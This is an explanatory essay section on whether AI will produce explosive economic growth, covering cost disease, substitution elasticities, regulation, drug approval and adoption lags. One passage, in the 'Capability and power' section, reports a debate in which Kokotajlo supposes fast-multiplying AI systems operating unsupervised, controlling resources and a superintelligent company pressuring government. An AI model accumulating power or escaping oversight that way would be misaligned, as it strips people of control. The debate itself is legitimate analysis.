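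Cowen also rejects the models that most readily produce explosive growth. In these models, more people have more ideas, so a huge population of AI workers would speed up growth. When Patel brought up the version by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, Cowen said it relied far too much on a single factor. He argued that the world's effective population had grown a great deal, yet many fields had become less innovative until very recently. Renaissance Florence, he said, had produced its art with about 60,000 people. He wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change its growth rate.

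Patel then asked whether the world could have reached its present wealth and technology with a tenth of the people. Cowen said no, because shrinking does more damage than growing does good. That may be true of a company that loses most of its staff, but Patel's question could equally be about a world that had always been smaller. If a large population helped make the world rich, adding billions of capable workers should matter too, even with diminishing returns.

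### Cost disease in numbers

Cowen's argument is a general form of what economists call cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did 200 years ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, nursing and schooling anyway, these services take up a growing share of spending, and their slow progress slows the growth of the whole economy more.

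Patel objected that this mechanism depends on a shortage of workers. If AI could give every barbershop, and not only Google, a thousand times as many workers, nothing would push up barbers' wages. Cowen answered that some other input would then run short, so wages are only one instance of the problem. Patel's objection also requires AI that can cut hair, and barbershops remain a slow sector until it can.

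How much a slow sector holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one good can replace another. Suppose that half the economy becomes ten times as productive and the other half doesn't change. A standard formula, in which σ is the elasticity, combines them:

total output = (½ × fast^r + ½ × slow^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

As the elasticity approaches 1, the formula becomes the square root of 10 × 1, so output rises to 3.2 times its old level. At 0.5, r is −1, and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its old level. At 0, people want the two goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so making ten times as much of only one doesn't raise output at all.

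Cost disease appears in the middle case, where the elasticity is 0.5. The fast half of the economy falls from 50 percent of spending to 9 percent because its products have become so cheap. If that half then becomes ten times as productive again, total output rises by only 9 percent.

So far everyone has stayed in their old job. Suppose instead that workers can move between the two halves of the economy, and that each half starts with 50. After the tenfold improvement, 9 workers in the fast half can roughly match the output of 91 in the slow half. Even at an elasticity of 0, both halves then produce about 1.8 times as much as before. As productivity in the fast half rises without limit, nearly all 100 workers end up in the slow half and total output approaches twice its original level.

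| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay | Output if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0 | No change | 1.8-fold |

These are all one-time increases in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long they take. A doubling of output means growth of about 15 percent a year if it takes 5 years, but only about 2.3 percent if it takes 30. A 30-year lag can therefore keep growth well below explosive rates even if the eventual gain is large. Erdil complained to Patel that economists often answer a forecast about growth rates with an argument about levels, by asking how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal can get. Even if there is a limit to how good haircuts can get, the economy could reach it quickly or slowly.

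Even over 30 years, though, a doubling would add more than four times as much to annual growth as Cowen expects. For the example to produce his figure, with nobody changing jobs, the elasticity would have to be about 0.18. It could instead be 0.5 if AI transformed only about a seventh of the economy, however productive that seventh became. This second version is fairly close to what Cowen told Sana, which was that few sectors are free of bottlenecks, and that call centres will be largely automated within ten years but are a small part of the economy outside places like Hyderabad.

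But Cowen expects people to change jobs. He predicts that some consultants and law partners who earn $2 million a year in Manhattan will end up earning $350,000 at an energy company in Houston, and that millions of people will run experiments to test AIs' ideas. If so, the slow parts of the economy will gain workers, and half a point looks low unless the moves take decades. He does think the moves will be slow, because employers find it hard to tell a 40-year-old to relearn an entire job.

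### What Erdil and Besiroglu want the objection to specify

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that cost disease exists but complain that people mention it without working out how much difference it makes. Besiroglu asked whether it means the economy will double every two years or every five. Erdil wanted people who raise the objection to specify which tasks AI won't improve, their share of output, and the elasticity of substitution. He said that if the resistant sector is small, automating everything else would still produce a lot of growth.

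Cowen has named the sectors and estimated their share, but he hasn't given an elasticity. His critics' work isn't very specific about this either. *GATE* (2025) is a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu used to work. It uses a single fixed number to describe how human and AI labour complement each other. Its documentation calls this quite simplified and says the real pattern is probably much richer. The model also leaves out rules that might keep AI from doing the work of lawyers and judges.

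Erdil also replied that workers would move, as in the example above. If AI automates remote work before physical work, software engineers could take physical jobs at much higher wages than those jobs pay today. He argued that this would raise output a lot even if the worst-performing task set the limit for everything. The arithmetic supports him, but it doesn't account for how quickly workers could move. Moving half of the workforce in five years would mean retraining tens of millions of Americans, many of them for jobs that require a licence. The explosive growth Erdil describes would require either that workers move quickly or that machines take over the physical work too.

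Patel then raised the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, making a product requires many tasks, and the product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If workers do ten tasks at 90 percent quality, the product has only 35 percent of its potential value. Cowen takes the model to mean that the worst performer sets the overall level, just as opponents can keep scoring against a basketball team's weakest defender. He expects the worst performer to be the human before long, so any further improvement in the AI would be largely wasted.

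Besiroglu found it funny that people use Kremer's model to argue for tight limits on growth. When several inputs are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result even if the others don't change, so output has no ceiling. Cowen's rule about the worst performer is a different model, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0. Besiroglu is right about multiplication, but his conclusion requires an input that can grow without limit, and in Kremer's model no task can exceed 100 percent quality. If AI does nine of the ten tasks perfectly and a human does the last one at 90 percent, the product reaches 90 percent of its potential value. This is 2.6 times its previous value, and it can't improve further until the human does. Firms could make more of the product, but only as fast as they could find people for the tenth task.

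Patel suggested a version of this in which humans might contribute nothing, or less than nothing, and so ruin the whole product. Besiroglu asked why humans would still be involved, and Erdil pointed out that nobody would keep workers who reduce output. The main disagreement is over whether firms can leave people out. Cowen told Sana that people will still have to persuade others, do physical tasks, accept legal liability and deal with politicians, and that most of the economy won't run on AI alone for the next 20 or 30 years.

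### The chip that repays itself

Besiroglu gave Patel a calculation as an example of the specific predictions he wanted from economists. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, costs about $30,000 and does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as some estimates for the human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. Owners could then buy more chips, so Besiroglu thought the economy could double in about a year.

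The calculation assumes the software exists, although Erdil didn't expect it to until around 2045. It also depends on how much computation a brain does, and estimates of that vary by several orders of magnitude. If replacing one worker took 100 chips, they would cost $3 million and take 30 to 60 years to pay for themselves. If a single chip is enough, the calculation is too conservative in one respect, because a chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year and a full-time employee works about 2,000.

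Running costs have little effect on the repayment time. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so a year of continuous work takes about 6,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $600 at ten cents each. Servers, networking and buildings matter more, but if they doubled the initial cost, repaying it would still take a little over a year at the lower wage.

The assumption about wages is weaker. The first thousand chips could perhaps earn what people earn, but a hundred million would compete with each other as well as with people, pushing the price of remote work down towards the cost of running a chip. This is cost disease again, because prices fall fastest in the sector that improves fastest. Unless demand for remote work grew as quickly as the supply, each new chip would take longer to repay its cost than the last.

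By Erdil's figures, doubling the number of AI workers without adding capital would raise output by only about 50 percent. He estimates that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital raises it by about 0.3 percent. To double output, owners would also need more factories, power stations and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu agree, and say repeatedly that everything has to scale at once. Their calculation shows that investors would have an extremely strong reason to buy more chips once the software existed, but it doesn't show how fast anyone could build the chips and everything that goes with them.

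### Where economists disagree

Besiroglu had already debated these questions with the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 percent a year, lasting for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, assuming AI that can do most or all of what people do.

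Clancy used a simple model in which inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers retrain for the rest, each remaining task has twice as many people and progress is twice as fast. If machines instead take over 1 percent of the tasks each year while each task becomes 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators but growth didn't speed up. In his model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

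Besiroglu accepted that explosive growth would most likely require accelerating or full automation, and expected AI to provide it, because computing power grows with investment in a way that the supply of workers doesn't. He also thought that AI could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if it could only ever do 75 percent of tasks. The size of the increase depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited productivity in those 75 percent and workers free to move to the rest, output would rise 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, about 7-fold at 0.3 and 4-fold at 0. A 7-fold rise over ten years would be explosive growth of about 22 percent a year, but the same rise over 30 years would be growth of less than 7 percent a year.

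Clancy replied that there would be "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than a single one that would prevent an explosion. Crops take time to grow, audiences have only so many hours in the day, and advertisers might use AI mostly to take customers from each other. Besiroglu answered that firms could get around many delays by spending more, for example by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy found this speculative, though his own forecast depends on many delays that nobody has measured.

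In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, a number Cowen did not give. One review of research on how easily machines replace labour finds a typical value of 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Those figures include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also point out that payments for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of income in the late 1990s and have since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing is a poor substitute for everything else, its share of income should fall as it becomes more abundant.

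At this elasticity, unlimited productivity in software, which is about 2 percent of the economy, would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain would be about 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the same 19 percent, from a later article by Jones, as a reason to expect modest growth. But in this calculation displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and doubled the labour available there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent, even without more machines. Erdil's point about reallocation therefore matters a lot even when bottlenecks are severe.

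Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, and the outcome depends mostly on how fast machines improve. If the gap between machines and people keeps widening by 3.6 percentage points a year, as it has across American private business, income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its current trend, which is close to Cowen's guess. If the gap widens by 9.5 points a year everywhere, as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both cases use an elasticity of 0.3. Jones (2026) raised the fast case to 13 percent growth by 2040 in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May 2026 that shares its title with the later article.

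Which case is more realistic depends partly on whether AI follows the pattern of past automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. By their estimate, growth came mainly from giving machines more tasks, and less from improving them at tasks they already did. However, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when firms had automated each task, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

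Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, innovation helps all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong incentives to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and it doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas. Clancy answered the point about incentives by saying that bottlenecks have always attracted investment, and growth still hasn't accelerated. He can't answer the point about digital workers the same way, because no earlier technology could do most of what a person does.

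Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which uses an elasticity of 0.2. The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. It predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, after which energy might be the main limit. The argument is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do every task. The date for robots is much less certain, and the post is extrapolating when it claims that progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work.

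The economist Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, combines parts of both views. When Greenberg (2026), in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, asked him whether economists agree that AI will raise income per person, Korinek called the question hugely contentious. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu had estimated an effect of about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Korinek explained that such estimates multiply two small numbers, the share of tasks that AI affects and the gain in each task, which gives a tiny result. Acemoglu made his estimate about two years before the interview, when AI was much weaker. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 points, about ten times as much.

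In 2023, Korinek forecast 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year for a decade. That would leave GDP about 16 percent higher, a gain that would take 30 years at Cowen's extra half point a year. Korinek now thinks that AI able to improve itself could bring double-digit growth, perhaps in three years and perhaps in ten, but only if machines also take over much of physical production. He puts purely cognitive work at 10 to 20 percent of the economy, well below Jones and Tonetti's third. With his share, their formula gives a gain of only 5 to 10 percent from automating all such work. He thinks the best argument against an explosion is that extra intelligence may bring strongly diminishing returns.

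Other recent models also disagree. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Because the economy shifts towards other sectors, AI's lasting effect on annual growth would be less than 0.04 percentage points, well below Cowen's half point. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if task automation spreads fast enough.

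The half point is at least a common guess. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, half a point above the usual medium-term baseline. Even AI company employees don't typically forecast explosive growth, though this agreement doesn't make the figure right.

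Much of the remaining disagreement is about physical work. Cowen told Sana that he was describing a world without universal humanoid robots, while the explosive growth Erdil and Besiroglu describe requires AI that can replace workers flexibly. If capable robots become cheap in the 2030s, the bottlenecks Cowen describes will ease in construction, care and much other work that AI on a computer can't do. Hospitals, schools and government offices would still have to allow the robots, and Erdil told Patel that he thought regulation was the strongest argument against explosive growth.

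## How far law and public opposition can slow AI

A hospital that wanted AI to take over some of its doctors' work might have to wait for a regulator to approve the system. Its lawyers would ask who pays if the system harms a patient, and some staff and patients might not want it. Approval, liability and public opposition cause different kinds of delay, though podcast guests often call them all "regulation". Companies can roughly predict how long approval will take. Liability stops being an obstacle once somebody agrees to bear the risk. There may be little public opposition yet, but it could grow as AI gets better.

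Cowen expects people to be a large part of the problem. When Patel pressed him in 2024 to name specific bottlenecks, he answered "Humans. Here they are" and greeted the conference audience as examples. He expects much more opposition once AI changes what the world looks like. He thinks it will come mainly from people who can see the benefits but raised their children for a different kind of world and don't want this one, rather than from people who fear a catastrophe. He predicted a massive fight and declined to guess how it would end.

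People can slow AI without passing a law. Cowen also mentions slow adopters and employees who hate AI, and Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him listing human stupidity and institutional sluggishness as obstacles, alongside regulation, energy and data. The delay in electrifying factories ended as owners learned how to use electric power, but if Cowen is right, faster change from AI would provoke more resistance. A calm reception today would then be weak evidence of how people will react when AI starts replacing them.

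New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which Cowen again attributed his modest growth forecast to human bottlenecks. He also predicted that AI will leave some high-status people worse off, and called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. Lawyers, doctors and academics are good at defending their professions, which could slow adoption, but a government that needs growth to pay its debts has a strong reason to overrule them.

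Besiroglu told Patel that AI could have deep public support, because wages might stay high for a while and many Americans own homes or retirement accounts that would soar in value. Erdil thought people get their sense of how hard deployment is from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight. Those would be more useful with less regulation, he said, but none offers gains on the scale of AI. That is a fair point about scale, but housing shows that opposition also depends on who receives the gains. Existing residents can block new homes because most of the benefit would go to people who don't live there yet. Similarly, AI could make a country much richer and still face opposition from a majority who expect to lose their jobs.

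In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, the chief executive of Microsoft also worried that a democracy can't stay stable if all the returns go to capital and none to labour. But he expected the biggest limit on powerful AI to be the legal system, which assumes that humans own property, have rights and bear liability. He said nobody can deploy such an AI today unless a human agrees to cover the harm it does. He thought no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

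Laws slow AI more when they require a person to check its work than when they only make someone liable for its mistakes. If a doctor has to review every decision, AI can't do more work than doctors have time to review. But a single solvent company can accept liability for a million copies of a system. A driverless taxi firm already takes responsibility for its cars in a similar way, with nobody in the driver's seat. This kind of liability adds the cost of insurance and delays use until errors are rare enough to insure, but it doesn't require a person for every machine.

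### How long a cure would take

Amodei used curing disease as his example of a slow benefit. Even with a "country of geniuses in a data center", he told Patel, someone would have to discover each cure, manufacture it and take it through the regulatory process. He said it took a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and that the Gates Foundation and others are still trying to eradicate polio. He considers polio the hardest case and expects most of AI's benefits to spread faster.

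The history of the Covid vaccines gives an idea of which steps AI could shorten.

| Step | Covid vaccines | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Moderna settled its design in two days, after decades of earlier research | Most of the reasoning and design | Laboratory and animal experiments |
| Trials | March to November 2020 | Choosing candidates, recruiting patients, analysing results | Waiting for effects to appear in people |
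| Review | Three weeks for Pfizer's emergency authorisation | Preparing and checking documents | Decisions by officials |
| Manufacturing | Companies built up capacity during the trials | Designing the process | Building and inspecting plants |
| Distribution | Open to all US adults by April 2021 | Planning deliveries | Money, staff and people's consent |

Amodei's figure of a year and a half is about right for rich countries, but in July 2021 only about 1 percent of people in low-income countries had received even one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

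Clinical trials are the hardest step to speed up. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, gave half of them a placebo, and waited until 170 had caught Covid. A smarter AI could have chosen places where the virus was spreading faster, but it would still have needed the infections to know the result. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, as a substitute.

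AI could still make trials much smaller by finding more effective drugs. The number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. This supports Amodei's argument that regulators designed much of the current process for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and could relax it for drugs with obvious benefits. Safety testing is harder to shrink, because researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case of a serious side effect to be 95 percent confident that it strikes fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, however well the drug works.

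Cowen argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the extra discoveries wouldn't help until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changes, because the limit is how fast the agency approves drugs. Amodei similarly worries that the approval pipeline will get "jammed up". But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if none of the trials got shorter. Cowen himself told Patel that a drug that once took 20 years might take 10, with clinical trials and regulation still at the end.

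Amodei placed the remaining struggle against polio in remote parts of Africa, but the World Health Organization certified Africa free of the wild virus in 2020. It survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and mistrust keep vaccinators away from some children. The US licensed the first vaccine in 1955, and American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 1,000 in 1962. The adoption lag was therefore about seven years if measured by American cases, but is more than 70 if measured by eradication. The lags for AI cures could vary as widely, and those at the short end would be enough to transform medicine in rich countries.

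### Whether one permissive country is enough

Erdil told Patel that he takes the regulation argument so seriously because the world has "a surprising ability to coordinate" on leaving some technologies alone. Patel suggested human cloning as an example, and Erdil agreed. Erdil thought AI was less likely to be left alone, because cloning touches on other taboos and matters less to national security. Besiroglu added that cloning is also less valuable. Even so, Erdil thought it reasonable to give effective global restrictions, perhaps backed by sanctions, a 10, 15 or even 20 percent chance. He said they might not stop AI from spreading but could slow it enough that growth never becomes explosive.

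A country gives up almost nothing by refusing to clone people, so governments have had little reason to break with others and allow it. Refusing AI, however, could leave a country behind its rivals in both income and weapons.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth. They expected restrictions on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear energy, which has held the industry back. Arms control gives limited support for expecting AI to spread rapidly, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test. Spread to nine countries would still be more than enough if the question is whether anyone will build an economy that runs on AI.

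They also doubted that governments could enforce limits for long. Governments can monitor large training runs as long as those runs need enormous data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The paper cites an estimate that image-recognition algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. If that applied to AI generally, a limit on training would have to become ten times stricter every two and a half years to keep blocking the same ability. The paper's historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, workers and blueprints out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

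These are good arguments against a lasting worldwide ban on building AI, but they hardly apply to rules about how people use it. England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it, whereas a state that requires a human doctor is restricting its own hospitals. It can enforce the rule without monitoring every computer, because it knows where the hospitals are and can revoke their licences.

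The paper's model of bottlenecks suggests how much work such rules would have to protect. Suppose again that machines become infinitely productive at every other task, that displaced workers can move freely, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If f is the share of tasks reserved for people, total output rises by a factor of 1/f². Reserving 10 percent of tasks would still allow output to rise 100-fold, while reserving half would limit the rise to fourfold. Growth of 20 percent a year for a decade multiplies output by about six, so the law would have to reserve about 40 percent of tasks to keep average growth below that. The sectors Cowen expects to be slow make up roughly half the economy, but they include a lot of billing, scheduling and record-keeping that hardly anyone wants to reserve for people. Rules about individual professions could delay a lot of change, but they would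 have to be extremely broad to prevent explosive growth on their own.

Erdil mainly argues that countries will respond differently, and that one permissive jurisdiction could be enough. He told Patel that Britain and the Netherlands led the Industrial Revolution while countries with less suitable cultures or governments had to catch up, and he expects differences in growth to follow regulatory borders. Patel objected that Erdil and Besiroglu also believe an AI economy needs the rest of the world's supply chains, and asked what would happen if the US disliked explosive growth in the United Arab Emirates and imposed an embargo.

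Besiroglu found it plausible that once a country had revealed how powerful AI was, an embargo would prevent it from growing explosively. He added that other governments would then have a reason to copy its policies as well as to isolate it. Erdil said a large country like the US could still achieve explosive growth alone if everyone else refused to adopt AI, although starting from a smaller base without foreign suppliers would be harder.

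This rescues the argument but narrows it considerably. The Emirates have about 11 million people and depend on chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make. A country like that needs more than its own government's permission. When Patel suggested that AI might take off somewhere with more accommodating laws, Nadella made a similar point, replying that the world already imposes consequences on rogue states. "One permissive jurisdiction" therefore means one with enough people, land and industry to manage without the others, which may leave only the US, China and perhaps the European Union. If the US and China were the only two that mattered, and each independently had a one-in-three chance of severely restricting AI, the chance that both would do so would be about 11 percent. That is within Erdil's range, though the two decisions wouldn't be independent.

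An embargo would also have to withstand pressure from the financial interests opposed to it. Amodei told Patel that almost everyone in Congress agrees with limiting chip sales to China, yet the US sells the chips because so much money is at stake. He regrets this, but it is also why he thinks rich countries will find it hard to block a useful product. Chip sales are a special case, though, because the sellers are a few huge companies, which are far better organised than the patients who would benefit from getting a drug sooner.

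Even if a country with permissive AI rules succeeded, it would export only some of the benefits. It could sell software, machines and perhaps medicines, if foreign regulators approved them, but not local services such as a taxi ride in Manhattan or a lesson in a Los Angeles classroom. Services elsewhere could therefore change slowly even while that country's economy boomed.

### Capability and power

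Narayanan thinks that societies should decide how quickly to hand things over to AI. In the Bankless debate, the hosts raised his essay's distinction between capability, which belongs to the AI system, and power, which is the set of permissions people give it. An AI that could run a factory wouldn't automatically have the right to own one, and nobody has to let it accumulate wealth or lobby a government.

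Kokotajlo asked the audience to imagine a million aliens, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, whose population doubles every six months. Within a few years they would outnumber humanity. Narayanan replied that this is a choice, because people would have to let whole groups of AI systems operate unsupervised and control resources. Most of the people making that choice would work in schools, banks, hospitals and law firms, and he thought they would be giving up a crazy amount of power for a small gain in efficiency.

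The two men disagree about the size of that gain. A bank loses little by keeping people in charge if AI is only slightly better than a person who uses AI as a tool. But if AI is much faster and cheaper, the bank may lose its customers to one that doesn't keep people in charge, and only a rule covering all banks can protect it. So Narayanan's choice gets harder to maintain as AI improves, though he is right that capability and power are different.

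He also warned that forecasting a race can cause one. If each side expects the other to suspend civil liberties and organise its economy around AI, both have a reason to do so, and he thought this was the only reason they would. He called the view of AI as normal technology a prescription as well as a prediction. This makes the view harder to use as an objection to short timelines, because anyone who relies on it has to predict what governments will do, not only what they should do.

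Kokotajlo said his biggest concern about *AI 2027* was that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he thought the companies were already aiming for the kind of future it describes. He said capability and power are separable in principle, but he expected the government to give way if a company with superintelligence told it that China was about to release its own version into the economy. He called this a prediction about politics, not technology. He agreed with Narayanan that a society in that position would already have made serious mistakes.

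Narayanan answered that AI companies are less powerful than people claim. Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, so he thought campaigners could mobilise enough opposition to stop an authoritarian partnership between government and the industry, and should start preparing now. He sees this public reaction as a safeguard for democracy. Cowen expects much the same reaction but treats it as an obstacle to growth.

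### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Driverless taxis are a fairly clean test of how rules affect adoption, because the same technology operates under different laws in different cities. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its first New York permit, issued in August 2025, allowed only tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Snow and heavy traffic might have delayed a New York service anyway, but the law ruled out a driverless one. After a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept expanding. The rules delayed use in some places and removed one company, but the technology still spread where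 it was allowed.

Approval has been much less of an obstacle for medical software than for drugs. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Makers usually only have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. An AI that reads scans can therefore reach hospitals years before a drug that AI discovered at the same time. Delays in using the software have more to do with money, trust and liability than with approval.

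Schools are a better example of political resistance. Education Week (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest US districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban applies to elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students. New York had blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. The return of the ban after years of widespread use fits Cowen's prediction that opposition grows as the effects become visible. But a district has little control over what children do on their phones at home, and another reversal is possible.

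Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These are the everyday grievances Cowen had in mind. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. This is some evidence for Narayanan's view that the companies can lose politically. It doesn't really test Kokotajlo's prediction, which concerns what a company with superintelligence could get from a president in private.

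New laws won't necessarily slow adoption. Amodei told Patel that he wants stricter safety rules and lighter regulation of AI's health benefits, and Congress could pass such safety rules without restricting how hospitals or offices use AI. Patel was more worried about bills like one introduced in Tennessee in December 2025, which would make it an offence to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei called the bill dumb, but said that the vast majority of such state bills never pass and that officials are often lenient in interpreting the ones that do.

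President Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Two weeks after the election, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Unless he changes his mind, rules that slow AI in the US before 2029 are more likely to come from states, courts, school boards and professional bodies than from Congress. They will probably differ from place to place, as the rules for driverless taxis already do.

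## Whether AI agents can be hired like new employees

Where the law lets a firm use AI, somebody at the firm still has to put it to work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades across the economy, because firms will have to reorganise around the technology. People who expect a much shorter lag often reply that a good enough AI could simply take a job, as a new employee does. Their argument goes like this:

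1. Firms already know how to take on people.
2. A new worker becomes productive within about six months, even in a difficult job.
3. An AI that can fully substitute for a person can do the job as it stands, so the firm doesn't have to redesign anything.
4. Once such an AI exists, the adoption lag is therefore a matter of months.

Firms know how to hire people. American employers make about five million hires a month, in an economy with about 160 million jobs. The disagreement is over how closely an AI would have to resemble a person for that experience to be useful, and how close current agents come.

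### From schlep to sonic boom

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of the drop-in worker in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He explained it to Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* on the day he released the essays. He agreed with Cowen about the AI of the time. A business could get a lot out of a model like GPT-4, he said, but only by changing how its people worked, which takes a lot of "schlep", or tedious effort. He expected that before most businesses had made that effort, a much more capable system would arrive that needed hardly any. He thought that by 2027 or 2028, an agent would join video calls, take on a project, write a first draft, ask for feedback and test its own code. He called this a "sonic boom", because firms would suddenly get the gains they could have had earlier from weaker models.

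Aschenbrenner gave the example of a software engineer. An intermediate model could make the engineer more productive, but only if the engineer chose to use it and learned how. A model that does the engineer's whole job doesn't need the engineer's cooperation. Aschenbrenner therefore thought AI might have to be better than a task requires before firms found it easy to use. He was very pessimistic about startups that build products around intermediate models, since a better model would make their integration work worthless.

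If he is right, slow adoption today is weak evidence of how fast adoption will be later. Some firms may be right to wait. If a firm needs a year to adapt its work to a current model, and expects that in 18 months a new model will need no such adaptation, it would benefit from the effort for only six months. But programmers, whom Aschenbrenner chose as his example, have already seen some of the gains he expected in the boom. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that large banks and drug companies were buying its coding agent.

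Erdil gave his version of this argument in April 2025, when Patel asked why firms wouldn't need time to learn what AI was good for. Besiroglu said that ChatGPT had spread extremely fast, and Patel objected that it was a purely digital service. Erdil then said that companies have long experience of onboarding people, and that six months is enough even in a particularly difficult job. He thought firms could take on AI workers in the same way, provided they didn't also have to discover a lot about how to use them. He added that firms do have to rearrange their work to benefit from current AI, and that this may be one reason growth has been slower than people expected. He therefore accepts the usual account of slow adoption for AI that assists people, but not for AI that can replace them.

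He sets a high standard for replacing employees. He told Patel that people wrongly think of a job as one named task. Booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time, so an AI that booked flights perfectly would automate little of the job. This is one reason his date for a drop-in remote worker was as late as 2045.

Erdil's short adoption lag and his late arrival date depend on each other. The more an AI must be able to do to count as a drop-in worker, the less a firm will have to change when it arrives, but the later it will arrive. Suppose that an AI able to do an accountant's job after some reorganisation appears in 2028, and one that needs no reorganisation appears in 2036. A forecaster can add several years to 2028 or some months to 2036. Adding only months to 2028 would be inconsistent, because the short lag assumes an AI that needs no reorganisation.

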